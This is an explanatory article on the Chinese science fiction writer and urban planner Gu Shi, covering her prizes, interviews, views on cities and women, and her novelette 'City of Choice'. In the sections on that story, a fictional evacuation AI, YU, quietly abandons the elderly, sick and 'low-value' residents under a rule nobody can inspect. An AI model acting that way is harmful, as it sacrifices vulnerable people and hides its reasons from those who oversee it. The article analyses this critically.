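# Gu Shi on AI, Cities and Women in Science Fiction: Her Interviews and Essays

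## Who is Gu Shi, and where has she stated her views?

Gu Shi (顾适, born 1985) is a Chinese science fiction writer who also works as an urban planner in Beijing. Her stories deal with artificial intelligence, gene editing, human hibernation and how future cities are run, and since about 2020 curators, journalists and fellow writers have asked for her views on these subjects. Her few answers appear in a gallery conversation, a podcast, a magazine roundtable, a report of a panel and an interview with a Chinese business news company. Some of these sources are much closer to her own words than others.

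### Two careers

Gu studied urban planning at Tongji University in Shanghai and then took a master's degree at the China Academy of Urban Planning and Design, a national planning institute. She has worked as a researcher in the academy's Urban Design Institute since 2012, according to *Gu Shi*, a short biography from XPRIZE, the American foundation that included her in a 2019 anthology about the oceans. Her first stories appeared in 2011, in magazines such as *Science Fiction World* and *Super Nice*, and she has continued both careers since.

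The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Gu Shi* places her early work within a Chinese tradition of science fiction meant to teach, but finds it unusually concerned with how scientific progress affects people's feelings and morals. Its example is "Chimera", about a scientist whose genetic experiments save her son. The scientist is unnamed, and her husband and son narrate the story. S. Qiouyi Lu and Ken Liu's translation, published in the online magazine *Clarkesworld* in March 2016, established Gu's reputation among English-language readers.

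Gu's first collection, *Möbius Continuum*, appeared on 8 April 2020 and gathered eight years of work. Tongji University's *Tongji alumna GU Shi launches the first science fiction short-story collection* (2020) lists AI, memory access and brain-computer interfaces among its subjects. Her second collection, *2181 Overture* (2024), has eight stories, which The World of Chinese's *Seven Chinese Sci-Fi Writers You Should Be Reading in 2026* (2026) describes as being about women, the ethics of AI and future cities. She also edited *The Strange Girl*, an anthology of science fiction by Chinese women published in January 2026.

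### The prizes, and the readers abroad

Profiles of Gu tend to open with her awards, whose names can mislead. China's two leading science fiction prizes are the Galaxy Award (*Yinhe* in Chinese) and the Xingyun Award. The Galaxy is the older of the two, and ASU News' *Climate Imagination Fellows inspire visions of resilient climate futures* (2021) calls it the country's most prestigious. *Xingyun* means "nebula", so English-language writers often call that award the Chinese Nebula, or simply the Nebula, as The World of Chinese does. It is unrelated to the American Nebula Award, which Gu has not won.

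Writing Chinese's *Gu Shi 顾适* (2023), a page from a project at the University of Leeds that introduces Chinese authors to English readers, credits her with two Galaxy and three Xingyun awards. The individual titles bear the count out:

- "Chimera" took the Xingyun gold award for best novella in 2016.
- "Möbius Continuum", the title story of the first collection, won the Galaxy Award for best short story in 2017.
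- "Gambling Brain" won the Galaxy Award for best novella and a Xingyun silver.
- "Introduction to *2181 Overture*, Second Edition" won the Xingyun gold for best short story.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists "Chimera" as a Galaxy winner, but this conflicts with the other accounts and is probably a mistake. A later story, "City of Choice", about a planner and an evacuation AI, was shortlisted for the Xingyun for best short story but lost to Cheng Jingbo's "Let the White Deer Roam", according to Locus' *2024 Xingyun Awards Winners* (2024).

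Gu Shi's best-known distinction outside China is being a finalist for a 2024 Hugo Award. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention, or Worldcon, nominate and vote for the Hugos. That year's convention, held in Glasgow, listed "Introduction to *2181 Overture*, Second Edition", in Emily Jin's translation, among the finalists for best novelette, a length between the short story and the novella (Glasgow 2024, 2024). Naomi Kritzer's "The Year Without Sunshine" won, according to Locus' *Hugo, Lodestar, and Astounding Awards Winners* (2024).

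Gu's place on the 2024 shortlist may owe as much to Chinese fans as to foreign ones, so it is limited evidence of her standing in the West. The previous Worldcon had met in Chengdu, and its members could still nominate for 2024. Women Write About Comics' *Hugos, Heavenly Kings, and Chinese Science Fiction* (2024) gives this as the reason for that year's mix of Chinese and English-language works on the ballot. Gu's story had appeared in English in *Clarkesworld* in February 2023, but it had also won two prizes in China by then, the Xingyun gold and a Diaoyucheng award.

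The success of Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* helped bring Gu's work to English-language readers. The novel began as a serial in *Science Fiction World* in May 2006 and has since appeared in more than forty languages, as the columnist Zhang Shule recalls in TMTPost's *万万没想到！中国科幻，122岁啦*. Ken Liu's English version won the Hugo for best novel in 2015. Hao Jingfang's "Folding Beijing" won best novelette the next year, as Quartz's *China's William Gibson is a sci-fi writer wrestling with problems* notes. British and American publishers then wanted more Chinese science fiction, and Gu's stories appeared in the anthologies *Broken Stars* (2019), *Sinopticon* (2021) and *The Way Spring Arrives* (2022).

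Gu plays down the boom. In April 2022 she told Mary Kay Magistad, the host of Asia Society's *Sci-Fi Takes on Climate Change* (2022), that foreigners pay more attention to Chinese science fiction than the Chinese do. She thought they were curious about what the country will be like in ten or fifteen years. In China, Liu Cixin is the exception. Gu's own stories, she said, "only sell maybe 10,000 copies", despite her prizes. Telling friends in China that she writes science fiction gets about the same reaction as telling them that she likes to play football. The sales figure is an offhand estimate from before the Hugo shortlisting and her second collection. Still, it helps correct the impression profiles can give that a writer with five major Chinese awards must be a household name in China.

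### What she has said, and how it reached print

The earliest of the conversations is Angela YT Chan's *Changing Realities and Speculative Fictions in the work of Cao Fei*, published by the Serpentine Galleries in London. Chan, a curator, talks with Gu and the writer Regina Kanyu Wang about the films of Cao Fei, an artist who, like Gu, works in Beijing. The text is undated, but Gu mentions that the coronavirus is keeping people out of the shops, which suggests 2020. It is an edited dialogue in English, and the editing seems to have been light, since one of Gu's answers includes an untranslated Chinese saying. It is a good source for how she talks, but she was answering questions about someone else's art. When she remarks on how weird the world would become if people grew more like robots, she is describing her reaction to a film, *Asia One*, and it would be a stretch to read that as a forecast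 about automation.

The full transcript of the 2022 podcast records Gu's unrehearsed speech, including her hesitations, but she speaks only briefly. She appears near the start, in a few short clips linked by Magistad's narration, while the episode's long conversation is between Magistad, the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan and the American novelist Eliot Peper. Gu says that climate change leaves her "kind of terrified" and that for a science fiction writer disaster has become a background to the future. Listeners cannot tell what Magistad asked to prompt most of these remarks, or what Gu said between them.

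By then Gu had probably joined Arizona State University's Climate Imagination Fellowship, the project that produced most of her public comments on climate. It commissions fiction about positive climate futures. When ASU News announced the first four fellows in July 2021, the Chinese writer among them was Xia Jia. The 2022 annual report of the university's Center for Science and the Imagination lists Gu instead. Joey Eschrich, an editor on the project, has said he worked with her and the other three from 2021, so she must have joined within months of the announcement. The centre also lists events with the British Library, the Hay Festival in Arequipa and TED, though another fellow, Vandana Singh, gave the TED talk.

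The organisers of the commission asked for "positive climate futures" because they believed that stories of catastrophe leave many people feeling helpless. Gu wrote "City of Choice" and "Mothership Comes to the Heart of the Ocean" to that brief. This matters when quoting her later comments about hope, because she is partly explaining how she met the brief. Her tone was much darker on the podcast, where nobody had asked her to be hopeful.

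Gu Shi was due in Britain in October 2023 for the launch of *The Book of Beijing*, a Comma Press anthology of ten stories by ten authors, including her. Writing Chinese announced events with her and another contributor, Wen Zhen, in Manchester on the 15th and in Leeds on the 16th. These announcements are evidence only of a planned visit and don't record anything she said.

The next source, the one meant for Chinese readers, is a 2025 interview published by the youth desk of 36Kr, a Chinese technology and business news company. In it, Gu talks in the first person about her family, her work and the women in her stories. This should make it strong evidence of her views, but the English version reads like machine translation, so the general sense of her answers is more reliable than the exact wording.

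RADII's *Femininity and Chinese Identity*, an undated profile in an English-language magazine about Chinese culture, repeats some of the same interview secondhand. Its quotations from Gu may well be accurate, but its tone is promotional ("a creative writing powerhouse") and it credits 36Kr for only one passage, so the origin of the rest is unclear. It also wrongly calls "City of Choice" a novel. More seriously, it reports Gu's discovery that the women in Da Yu's family are absent from the legend of how he tamed China's great flood. Gu has explained elsewhere that she took her protagonist, Yu's wife Tushan Jiao, from that legend. Perhaps she told 36Kr that the legend contains little about how the wife lived, and the English version dropped the qualification. Claims that rest on RADII alone should therefore be marked as "reportedly" true.

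In the profile, Gu argues that fiction can help to head off a bad future. She gives the example of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, saying that people who know the book recognise the warning signs when real life starts to resemble it. In the earlier Serpentine conversation, Chan asked whether stories might make people rethink how they consume, and Gu replied, "I think we cannot change anything". She may have changed her mind between the two, which is why the dates are worth keeping. But she could also hold both views at once, because the earlier answer concerned shopping habits in the middle of a pandemic and the later one concerned political danger.

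Literary Hub's *On the Urgency of Climate Change, Creating Hope in a Crisis* (2025) is the best source for Gu's own account of her climate stories. Eschrich put four questions to Gu, Libia Brenda, Hannah Onoguwe and Vandana Singh shortly before MIT Press published the project's book, *Climate Imagination*, on 2 December 2025. Three of Gu's four answers run to two paragraphs or more, and all four are in fluent English, with no translator credited. She explains where "City of Choice" came from and what she wanted its central character to face. Eschrich co-edited the book and was interviewing her for its launch, so he did not press her on her answers. She admits that she has read hardly any Western climate fiction, giving the disaster film *2012* as an example of what she knows, and says she began to take part in discussions of the genre only after finishing both stories, which is a reason for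 caution in treating her as a theorist of climate fiction.

The most recent and shortest item comes from a March 2026 event in Beijing, where the China Writers Association and the China Science Writers Association hosted a discussion of what Chinese science fiction has to offer readers in other countries. Gu sat on a panel with the writers Baoshu and Liang Ling, and the scholar Fan Yilun moderated. The World of Chinese reported on the event in May and printed only one sentence of hers, in English, a question about who should hold power when disasters come. It shows what she was thinking about, but not her answer.

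Two other texts could pass for statements of Gu's views. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that she has denied being a particularly "female" voice in a male genre, but it does not say when or to whom, so the denial cannot be compared with what she told interviewers in 2025. She made it no later than September 2022, when the entry last changed. The other text, her Hugo-shortlisted *Introduction to 2181 Overture, Second Edition* (2023), is fiction throughout, although a reader looking for her essays could easily take it for one because of its title. It is the preface to an invented book, written by a narrator who woke from cryosleep in July 2088. The narrator's views on freezing people for the future are not evidence of Gu's own.

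Apart from the 36Kr interview, Gu said or wrote nearly all of this for foreign audiences, which affected the topics. People asked her about China's cities, Chinese legends and the climate, as outsiders might ask a Beijing planner who writes science fiction. None of the conversations in London, on the podcast or in *Literary Hub* was about artificial intelligence. She brought it up while discussing a film about workers or a story about a flood, usually in a sentence or two, and nobody asked a follow-up.

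## What does she say about letting AI decide who is saved?

At the Beijing panel in March 2026, Gu asked whether people should face climate change together or "give power to those who are more likely to survive" the disasters that follow. She did not mention artificial intelligence, but The World of Chinese prints the question right after its summary of "City of Choice" (which it calls "Choice of the City"), her novelette about the evacuation AI. The question makes most sense when read with that story, in which the city has already chosen to favor the likely survivors and built that preference into a machine.

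"Power" is an odd word for a question about rescue, because rescuing people first is different from letting them run the city. The magazine's English may be more pointed than the original Chinese. But rescue and power are related, since the people who survive a flood also decide how the city rebuilds and whom it protects next time. Liang Ling, who sat on the same panel, raised a similar worry that doesn't depend on AI. She has written about a company that sells delivery workers a sweet that doubles their speed and damages their health, and she asked the audience whether health, life and dignity still matter in a society chasing efficiency.

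### The plot of "City of Choice"

The novelette came out in the July 2023 issue of *Beijing Literature*, according to *Why Climate Change Is Missing From China’s Sci-Fi Boom* (2023), an article in Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine from Shanghai. Ken Liu says his English translation appeared in *The Climate Action Almanac* on 26 October 2023. The almanac is the online edition of the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Climate Imagination*, and both versions are free to read.

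The story takes place several decades from now in Ze City, where floods cover the roads, squares and lower floors every summer. According to Seamus Sullivan's review of the book in the online magazine Strange Horizons, cars carry emergency floats, and some apartment blocks have their own power plants, vegetable gardens and day cares so that residents can wait out the water. YU, or Da Yu, a navigation system named after the legendary flood-tamer, tells those who have to leave which way to go.

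Tushan Jiao, the protagonist, is a planner who helped design YU. The book's editors, Eschrich and Finn, recount in *Imagining a Writer's Toolkit for Hopeful Climate Futures* how she rescues two girls from a flood during a test of the system. The girls' parents die, and she brings the girls up with her own daughter. In Sullivan's account, she realises only later that YU had left the rest of the girls' family to die because it rated their odds of survival as worse.

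According to The World of Chinese, Tushan Jiao also notices that YU guides her quickly when her child is with her and slowly when she is alone, and it abandons the elderly and the sick. She can act on what she learns because her partner and boss leaves her the master key to the system when he retires. One of the adopted girls dies of illness. The other becomes a politician and, Gu says, hands Tushan Jiao a difficult problem at the end. Gu does not name the problem, but it is presumably the one Sixth Tone describes, which is whether to shut YU down when millions of people will die as a result. Tushan Jiao hesitates, and neither Gu nor the critics reveal her decision.

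### What YU counts

Readers of the story describe YU's rule differently. The World of Chinese says it is based on speed, while Strange Horizons says it is based on the odds of survival. Sixth Tone's critic thinks the system uses big data to identify "high-value individuals" and rescue them first. Eschrich and Finn, who edited the English text, describe an AI that learns from people to value some residents, and some factors, more than others. All of these could be true at different points in the plot.

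But the two rules would be wrong in different ways. A rule based on speed or odds can count every life equally and still disadvantage the old and sick, because getting them to safety takes more time and vehicles. A rule based on value counts some lives for more from the start, so a healthy dishwasher who could walk out in ten minutes might have to wait behind a frail millionaire. Many people who would accept a speed rule in an emergency would be appalled by that.

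The detail about the child suggests that YU does not decide by speed alone. A woman leading a child normally moves more slowly than a woman on her own, so a system that favoured only the fast would serve Tushan Jiao better when she was alone. Perhaps YU gives extra weight to children, or perhaps it counts two lives on one route as a better use of the road than one. Only the first rule judges some lives to matter more than others, but both would look the same to her from her car.

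YU's official purpose may also explain the favouritism. Sixth Tone describes that purpose as making escape more efficient overall and helping to "reduce casualties and economic losses". The economic goal could lead YU to favour the rich even if nobody instructed it to. Suppose YU can reach only one of two people, both equally far away, and the death of one would cost the city more in lost output. There will be one casualty either way, so the choice depends on economic losses, and the better-paid person gets the route.

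### Saving the most people, or giving everyone a chance

An invented example, taken from neither the story nor Gu, illustrates the conflict between saving the most people and treating them fairly. A city has 120 evacuation slots, each a seat or a stretch of road for a fixed time. Eighty residents are fast and need one slot each. Twenty are slow, because of age, illness or disability, and need four each. Evacuating everyone would take 160 slots, so some people will be left behind under any rule.

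| Rule | Fast survivors (of 80) | Slow survivors (of 20) | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest first | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Equal chance for all | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Slowest first | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Fastest-first uses 80 slots on the fast and has 40 left, enough for ten slow people. It saves 90 people, the most any rule can save, but everyone who dies is from the slow group, which loses half its members. A lottery that draws three quarters of each group uses 60 slots on the fast and 60 on the slow, and 75 people live. It saves five more slow people than fastest-first, but twenty more fast people die. A machine whose only goal is to maximise survivors will always produce the fastest-first result, even with no prejudice against the old in its code.

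Gu's closest answer to her own question appeared in Literary Hub (2025), a few months before the panel. She said she came to realise while writing the story that people should keep acting within their capabilities however bad things get, and "uphold fairness when making tough decisions". That probably rules out choosing fastest-first merely because it saves the most people, but it doesn't establish which rule to use instead. Fairness could mean giving everyone an equal chance, or helping those least able to help themselves, which in this city saves thirty fewer people than fastest-first. Fastest-first can also be defended as fair, because it counts each person equally and ignores wealth and rank.

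Gu also doesn't say how many lives in a hundred, if any, she would give up for a fairer result. A planner who had to program YU would need a formula for this, but it would be unreasonable to expect one from Gu, who was answering a question about how to write hopefully about the climate.

The example also shows that who is "more likely to survive" depends on the evacuation rule, not just on the people themselves. Slow people have a 50 per cent chance of survival under fastest-first and 75 per cent under the lottery, though their bodies are the same in both cases. If engineers trained the next version of the system on records from a fastest-first evacuation, those records would show that slow people tend to die. Officials would then have a seemingly sound statistical reason to leave them behind again.

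Some of the conflict is also avoidable, because how hard the choice is during the flood depends a good deal on what the city built years earlier. If ten of the twenty slow residents could safely stay in one of Ze City's self-sufficient blocks, the 120 slots would be enough for everyone else.

### Reasons nobody can inspect

Sixth Tone's critic calls YU's algorithm a black box, meaning that people can see its outputs but not the reasons for them. This is a different problem from a bad goal, since residents could at least argue against a cruel rule if the city published it, but would have no way of knowing that a secret rule was fair. In the invented city, a resident who heard that several slow neighbours had died could not tell whether they had lost a lottery, needed too many slots or scored badly on some measure of worth.

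Tushan Jiao gets further than that by comparing her journeys with and without her child. This is a sensible way to test a system that nobody can look inside, because changing one thing and keeping the rest the same shows whether that thing affects the output. But she has only her own trips to compare, and the water and traffic will have differed between them. She also knows what to look for because she is one of the designers, while an ordinary resident sees only one route on one night. Most of the people YU abandoned, who would have the best evidence against it, are dead.

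Still, calling the AI a "black box" can too easily excuse the people who train it. Eschrich and Finn describe how people train the AI, and what they teach it to value, as a key part of the plot. Even without reading the algorithm, residents can ask who set its goals or whose past evacuations it learned from.

### Who answers for the decision

Sixth Tone's critic asks whether decision-makers can escape ethical responsibility by passing their choices to an AI. Gu has not framed the issue this way in public, but it is a fair reading of the plot. A mayor who drew up a list of streets to evacuate first would have to defend it to the families on the other streets. With a system like YU, the mayor can blame the algorithm, the designers can blame the goal the city gave them, and the city can cite the number of survivors. In the story, even the last decision passes from a politician to a planner,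 who is her adoptive mother. Millions of lives depend on the system, and the planner has its master key only because her boss retired.

The same critic sees in YU a classic science fiction conflict between efficiency and equality. That description fits the evacuation rule better than the shutdown. Suppose that switching off the system in the invented city caused so much confusion that only 50 slots remained usable, and fast people took them all. Fifty people would survive, none of them slow, which is both less efficient and less equal than the result of any rule in the table. So switching off an unfair system does not necessarily make the evacuation fair. The obvious remedy is to keep YU and change its rule, but somebody would first have to find out what the rule is. As long as nobody can, Tushan Jiao can only leave the system on or switch it off. Both options are bad, and hesitating has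 the same effect as leaving it on.

Sullivan calls "City of Choice" the most pessimistic story in the book. He links YU to the cold, top-down thinking in one of the futures in Vandana Singh's "Three-World Cantata", where the powerful fence off the parts of the world they consider worth saving and abandon the rest. But he also credits Gu with treating human sacrifice as a choice rather than a grim necessity, which he sees as a last, desperate attempt to hold on to morality.

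Gu's own summary is much brighter. In Literary Hub she describes a mother who uses her professional knowledge to make the city more resilient and who repeatedly escapes danger with her three children, "aided by artificial intelligence". She leaves out the people YU abandons, the master key and the shutdown. The book's hopeful brief may explain some of these omissions, but YU does save people in the story, and if Sixth Tone is right about what a shutdown would do, it saves millions. The family in Gu's summary also gets the quick route when a child is on board. The help and the unfairness may well come from the same rule, and whether residents notice one or the other will depend on whether they get that route.

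### Her other remarks and stories about AI

In her known interviews and panel remarks, Gu does not discuss AI-written fiction, chatbots, the regulation of AI or how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The closest she comes is a passing remark in Literary Hub that most science fiction starts from crises, whether natural disasters or "AI-related catastrophes". She was explaining why hopeful stories are hard to write, not making a forecast.

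Other writers at the same events said more about AI, but Gu takes up none of their points in the published accounts. Chen Qiufan, who joined the March event by video, told the audience that truly vital writing can come only from what AI cannot replicate, such as a writer's memories and fears. He has also trained a language model on his own work and used it to write a character's delirium. Liu Cixin sent a message saying that machines are growing more intelligent while humans grow more disoriented. In the Literary Hub roundtable, Singh named generative AI among the things that make the present crisis harder.

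At least two more of her stories are about AI or algorithms, judging by their titles and reviews, but she has not discussed either in any known interview. Writing Chinese's *August 2023* (2023) notes that "The MagiMirror Algorithm" appears in *The Book of Beijing*, in Florence Taylor's translation, but does not describe the plot. "No One at the Wild Dock" (野渡无人) ran in *Clarkesworld* in January 2022. Myra Naik, who reviewed it for the site SFF Reviews, describes an AI that is curious like a child and struggles to learn at first, then slowly gains knowledge, skills and finally sentience. Naik found the changes in how it interacts with others moving and very different from the usual treatment of the subject. She also read the story as a comment on people's dependence on technology, but Gu has not said whether she shares that interpretation.

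## How does urban planning shape her view of technology and the future?

Gu's fullest account of how her planning work affects her fiction comes from the Literary Hub roundtable of late 2025, where Eschrich asked whether she had found it difficult to write hopefully about the climate. She said it was harder than she had expected, and attributed this partly to science fiction's tendency to start from a crisis. The futures in planners' forecasts, by contrast, are often "overly optimistic, idealistic, and hopeful blueprints". She tried to write something between the two.

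### Between the disaster and the blueprint

Gu gave no example of an overly optimistic plan, but her complaint is believable. A city plan is partly a forecast and partly a request for money and permission, and planners will struggle to get either if the plan predicts flooded streets. China's planning system also exists to make cities grow. Cui Guo, an urban planner, told the news site Semafor in 2023 that the system has difficulty responding to anything that restricts growth, including flood prevention.

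Novelists exaggerate in the other direction because trouble makes a better plot. Neither habit is based on evidence about what will happen, so a future halfway between them isn't more likely just because it is in the middle. Gu did more than take the midpoint. The danger in "City of Choice" is severe, with a flood every summer, but people have prepared for it, an idea she took from planning. Much of the story's technology, such as the self-sufficient apartment blocks, is the kind a city could budget for.

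Her definition of hope is just as practical. She accepts that the environment, the economy and people's state of mind could all become worse than they have ever been. People can still keep solving the problems in front of them, as far as their abilities allow, and she calls the courage never to give up "perhaps the greatest form of hope". Most people use the word differently, because someone could have hope in Gu's sense and still expect their city to flood. Bad news can't prove this kind of hope wrong, which makes it useful in a climate crisis, but it doesn't help anyone choose between actions. An engineer who spends a career raising a sea wall that will never be high enough is hopeful in Gu's sense, but may be wasting the city's money.

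Vandana Singh gave a similar answer at the same roundtable. She borrowed the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's phrase "optimism of the will" and described hope as a defiant stance against the powerful, who get their way when everyone else gives up, whereas Gu names no opponent. Libia Brenda found hope in working with others, as she wrote her novelette with four other writers, an artist and three scientists. A person can practise Gu's kind of hope alone or at home. When disasters break down wider social ties, she said, families become people's "final solid strongholds". This is a surprising remark from a planner, whose profession depends on working public institutions.

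Gu might never have written any of this without the fellowship at Arizona State University. The Center for Science and the Imagination's *2021/22 Annual Report* (2022) says that a grant from the ClimateWorks Foundation paid for it, with the United Nations' climate champions and TED Countdown as partners and the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson as senior adviser. Gu is not listed among the speakers at the autumn 2021 launch events, so she seems to have contributed mainly as a writer. Strange Horizons describes the resulting anthology as having four sections, and her two stories open and close one of them.

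In *A review of Climate Imagination*, Ezeiyoke (2026) objects that the anthology draws heavily on the utopian tradition but hardly uses the word "utopia". He suspects that the editors were avoiding the word's bad reputation, which comes partly from its association with Soviet communism and with regimes that suppress differences for a "common good". Gu's distrust of blueprints is milder, since she calls them too rosy but doesn't call them oppressive. Her story "City of Choice" goes further than her interview. Ezeiyoke quotes a character who doubts whether it can be right to sacrifice powerless people for a greater good, and he says the story left him angry, then happy, then angry again.

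### Repairing the city or replacing it

When "City of Choice" came out in 2023, Sixth Tone's critic welcomed it as a rarity. Chinese writers had touched on the climate since the 1990s, in works such as Liu Cixin's "Yuanyuan's Bubbles" and Chen Qiufan's *Waste Tide*, but most seemed more interested in the utopian possibilities of AI and the life sciences. The critic hoped Gu's story would push the genre in a new direction. Two years later, Gu still saw no trend. She told Literary Hub that there were few Chinese works about the climate, that publishers rarely promoted them as climate fiction, and that Chinese scholars mostly studied foreign examples.

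These are impressions, and any count would depend on what is labelled climate fiction. *Waste Tide* is mainly about people who recycle electronic waste, yet both Gu and the critic count it. Brenda pointed out that Latin American authors were writing about environmental damage long before anyone called it climate fiction, and the same could be true in China.

The critic is most interested in a dispute between two planners. Tushan Jiao, who designs "integrated compounds" that can withstand floods, prefers to improve the city gradually. Her younger rival, Dan Zhu, wants a completely new model of urban development. The critic leans towards Dan, arguing that real policymakers make only small adjustments because radical change might threaten their power. The critic also argues that young people have less say even though they have more at stake.

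Gradual repair can be too slow. If flood levels rise by 30 centimetres a decade and a city raises its walls by only 20, the walls will be half a metre too low after fifty years, even if the builders finish every stage on time. But a new kind of city might take decades to build, and until then nearly everyone would be living behind the old walls. Tushan and Dan could therefore both be right, and they would have to settle how to divide the budget between repairing the old city and building the new one.

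Gu has not said whose side she is on. Her definition of hope stresses present problems and available means, which sounds more like Tushan. She has also said that each generation's position and responsibilities lead it to different choices in a disaster, which would explain the quarrel but not show who is right.

### People as parts of a machine

Gu was gloomier about cities in her conversation with Chan, around 2020. Cao Fei's film *Asia One*, set in an automated warehouse, reminded her of an old saying about people whose limbs do no work and who cannot tell the five grains apart. An old farmer uses it in the *Analects* to rebuke a disciple of Confucius. Gu applied the saying to the film's characters and blamed industrialisation and urbanisation for changing people's connections with their surroundings. She said people in the countryside have roles in their daily lives, but in the city "we're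 part of a bigger machine".

When she talked about people becoming more like robots, she was mostly describing what modern work does to people. Her complaint would also apply to a warehouse without robots. She thought Cao was trying to fight this order, "maybe unsuccessfully", because it is so widespread.

Later in the conversation, when Chan asked about social change, Gu replied that city life gives people clearer individual roles, whereas rural life centres on the family. This can be reconciled with her earlier remark, with which it seems to conflict, because a part in a machine also has a clear role. Whether having such a role is a loss depends on what the person was doing before. Someone who used to farm may find a sorting job narrow, while a woman whose only recognised role was as a wife or daughter-in-law may be glad to have a job of her own.

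Gu called the pace and scale of China's urbanisation unprecedented and said it was normal for people to feel lost in it. But she also thought cities gave women a better chance of finding work.

### Cities and women's suicide

She then said that women used to be the group in China most vulnerable to suicide, "but now that has changed", and immediately added that many women hold city jobs. The order of her statements implies that the jobs caused the change, though she didn't say so directly.

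The change itself is real. In *The long-term changing patterns of suicide mortality in China*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2024) used national death records to track suicide rates from 1987 to 2020. The figures below are age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people.

| Group | 1987 | 2020 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural women | 33.96 | 4.44 | 87% |
| Rural men | 27.03 | 6.89 | 75% |
| Urban women | 12.89 | 2.84 | 78% |
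| Urban men | 7.51 | 4.20 | 44% |

Women's rates were higher than men's until about 1996 in the cities and 2005 in the countryside, and they have been lower since. The early records covered only about a tenth of the population and missed some suicides, but Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern after adjusting for underreporting and when using a separate international dataset.

The cause is harder to establish. Moving to the city cannot explain the whole fall, because the rate fell most steeply among rural women. Even if all of them had moved in 1987 and matched that year's urban rate, their rate would have dropped only to 12.89, almost three times the rural rate in 2020. Migration may still matter more than this comparison suggests. Wu and colleagues warn that how officials classify deaths as urban or rural may blur the two, so the rural figures could include some women with city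 jobs.

The theory closest to Gu's comes from the scholar Jing Jun, who, according to *How marital events explain the suicide rate among Chinese*, connects the decline with migration, which gave rural women economic independence and allowed those in unhappy marriages to divorce. *Relationship of the high proportion of suicidal acts involving ingestion of pesticides* explains the high rates of the past differently. Rural women's suicide attempts were much more likely to be fatal than those of women elsewhere, largely because of pesticides, but they were no more frequent. If that is right, restricting pesticides and improving emergency care would have saved many lives even if women's work and marriages had stayed the same. Wu and colleagues think that economic growth, urbanisation and reduced access to pesticides may all have contributed. Gu was right about the trend, but city jobs are probably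 only part of the reason for it.

### Predicting from the past

At the end of her conversation with Chan, Gu described Chinese history as "a cycle of little change" in which the present feels equally distant from the past and the future. "When you understand the history, you can predict the future," she said. But she had just called China's urbanisation unprecedented, and a repeating history can't help anyone predict something that has never happened before.

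She may have meant that circumstances change while people don't. Earlier she had said that the pandemic was changing people's lifestyles but not their attitudes to life, and that people online were already planning what to buy and where to go afterwards. If so, history is more useful for predicting how residents will behave in a flood than how high the water will rise.

By 2025 she was applying similar reasoning to floods. She told Literary Hub that if a flood as catastrophic as the one Da Yu tamed happened in the past, it "will undoubtedly have the potential to happen again", and that this gives science fiction about it practical significance. She is more careful here than in her earlier claim, since she says only that such a flood is possible.

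A planner also needs to know how likely a flood is. A flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year has about a 26 per cent chance of happening at least once in thirty years. If a warmer climate doubles the yearly chance to 2 per cent, the thirty-year chance rises to about 45 per cent. A legend cannot supply these probabilities, and even good historical records become less reliable as the climate changes. Da Yu's remedy may not work either. He dredged rivers so that the water could drain away, but Gu's future city also has to cope with rising seas, which make drainage harder.

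Still, the legend can correct the habit she criticised in planners. When they leave the worst flood out of a blueprint, they assume it won't come, and a story so well known in China is a good reminder that it might.

### What fiction can change

To be of practical use, though, fiction has to affect what people do. Gu's remark to Chan that "we cannot change anything" was about shopping, a daily habit. RADII reports that her example of a book that works as a warning was *The Handmaid's Tale*, which is about a regime that forces women to bear children. People can act on that kind of warning much more easily than they can change their habits, because they only have to be alarmed occasionally, when they recognise a law that leads in that direction, and object in time.

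However, climate change requires people both to change their habits and to become alarmed in time. A story might persuade residents to demand better flood defences, but by her earlier reasoning it would do little to change what they buy or how often they fly.

In RADII, she also recalls the critic San Feng's remark that the world did not become cyberpunk "precisely because cyberpunk was written". Cyberpunk is science fiction about advanced technology in societies where corporations hold most of the power. The remark is clever but very hard to test, because admirers of the books can credit them with preventing a bad future if it doesn't arrive and with predicting it if it does.

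Other writers, including the British novelist Charles Stross, think the influence has gone the opposite way. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) posted on his blog, Stross complains that rich technologists read cyberpunk and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Both views could be true, because a novel might alarm most of its readers but inspire a few rich ones, who might have more effect.

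Supporting the warning claim would require evidence that readers became better at spotting real dangers, not just quicker to worry. Gu says people recognise the signs when events "even slightly resemble" the book, but a reader who sees Atwood's regime in every new law will raise many false alarms as well as catching the dangerous ones. Comparing the novel's fans with everyone else would prove little, because people who already worry about women's rights are more likely to read it. A fairer test would randomly assign people to read either the book or an unrelated novel, then months later have both groups judge a mix of harmless and threatening laws. It would also have to record whether anyone acted on their judgement.

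The fellowship that commissioned Gu's climate stories needs similar evidence for its premise that hopeful stories do more good than frightening ones. Researchers could have one group read "City of Choice" and another read an ordinary disaster story, then check a few months later how many people in each group had gone to a meeting about flood defences.

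## What does she say about women and Chinese voices in science fiction?

Gu Shi said in her 2025 interview with 36Kr that two questions from foreigners changed how she writes. One was about the absence of women among prizewinners, and the other about the absence of China from her own stories.

### Two questions from abroad

The first came from a foreign fan around 2017. Women were doing well at the Hugos then, and Risingshadow's *2017 Hugo Awards* (2017) lists N. K. Jemisin as the winner of best novel and Seanan McGuire as the winner of best novella. Gu told the fan that people should judge a work by its text, not by its author's gender. The fan replied by asking whether it had been normal when only men won.

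The question doesn't refute Gu's principle, because someone can believe that judges should look only at the text and also suspect that they never have. But if judges had always followed that principle, a long run of male winners would mean that men had written all the best stories. Anyone who doubts that has to doubt either the judging or the earlier publishing decisions.

The second question was why there was no China in her stories. RADII adds that after "Möbius Continuum" won its Galaxy Award in 2017, English-speaking readers reportedly also asked why there were no female characters. Gu concluded from such exchanges that her gender, her nationality and the place she lives give her something other writers cannot offer.

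That is plausible, but she was already a Chinese woman living in Beijing when she wrote the stories that prompted the questions. Her background gave her the material, but she still had to decide to use it, and plenty of other Chinese women could supply some of the same material. Her claim is strongest as a reason to stop imitating Western novelists, who would always know their own countries better than she did.

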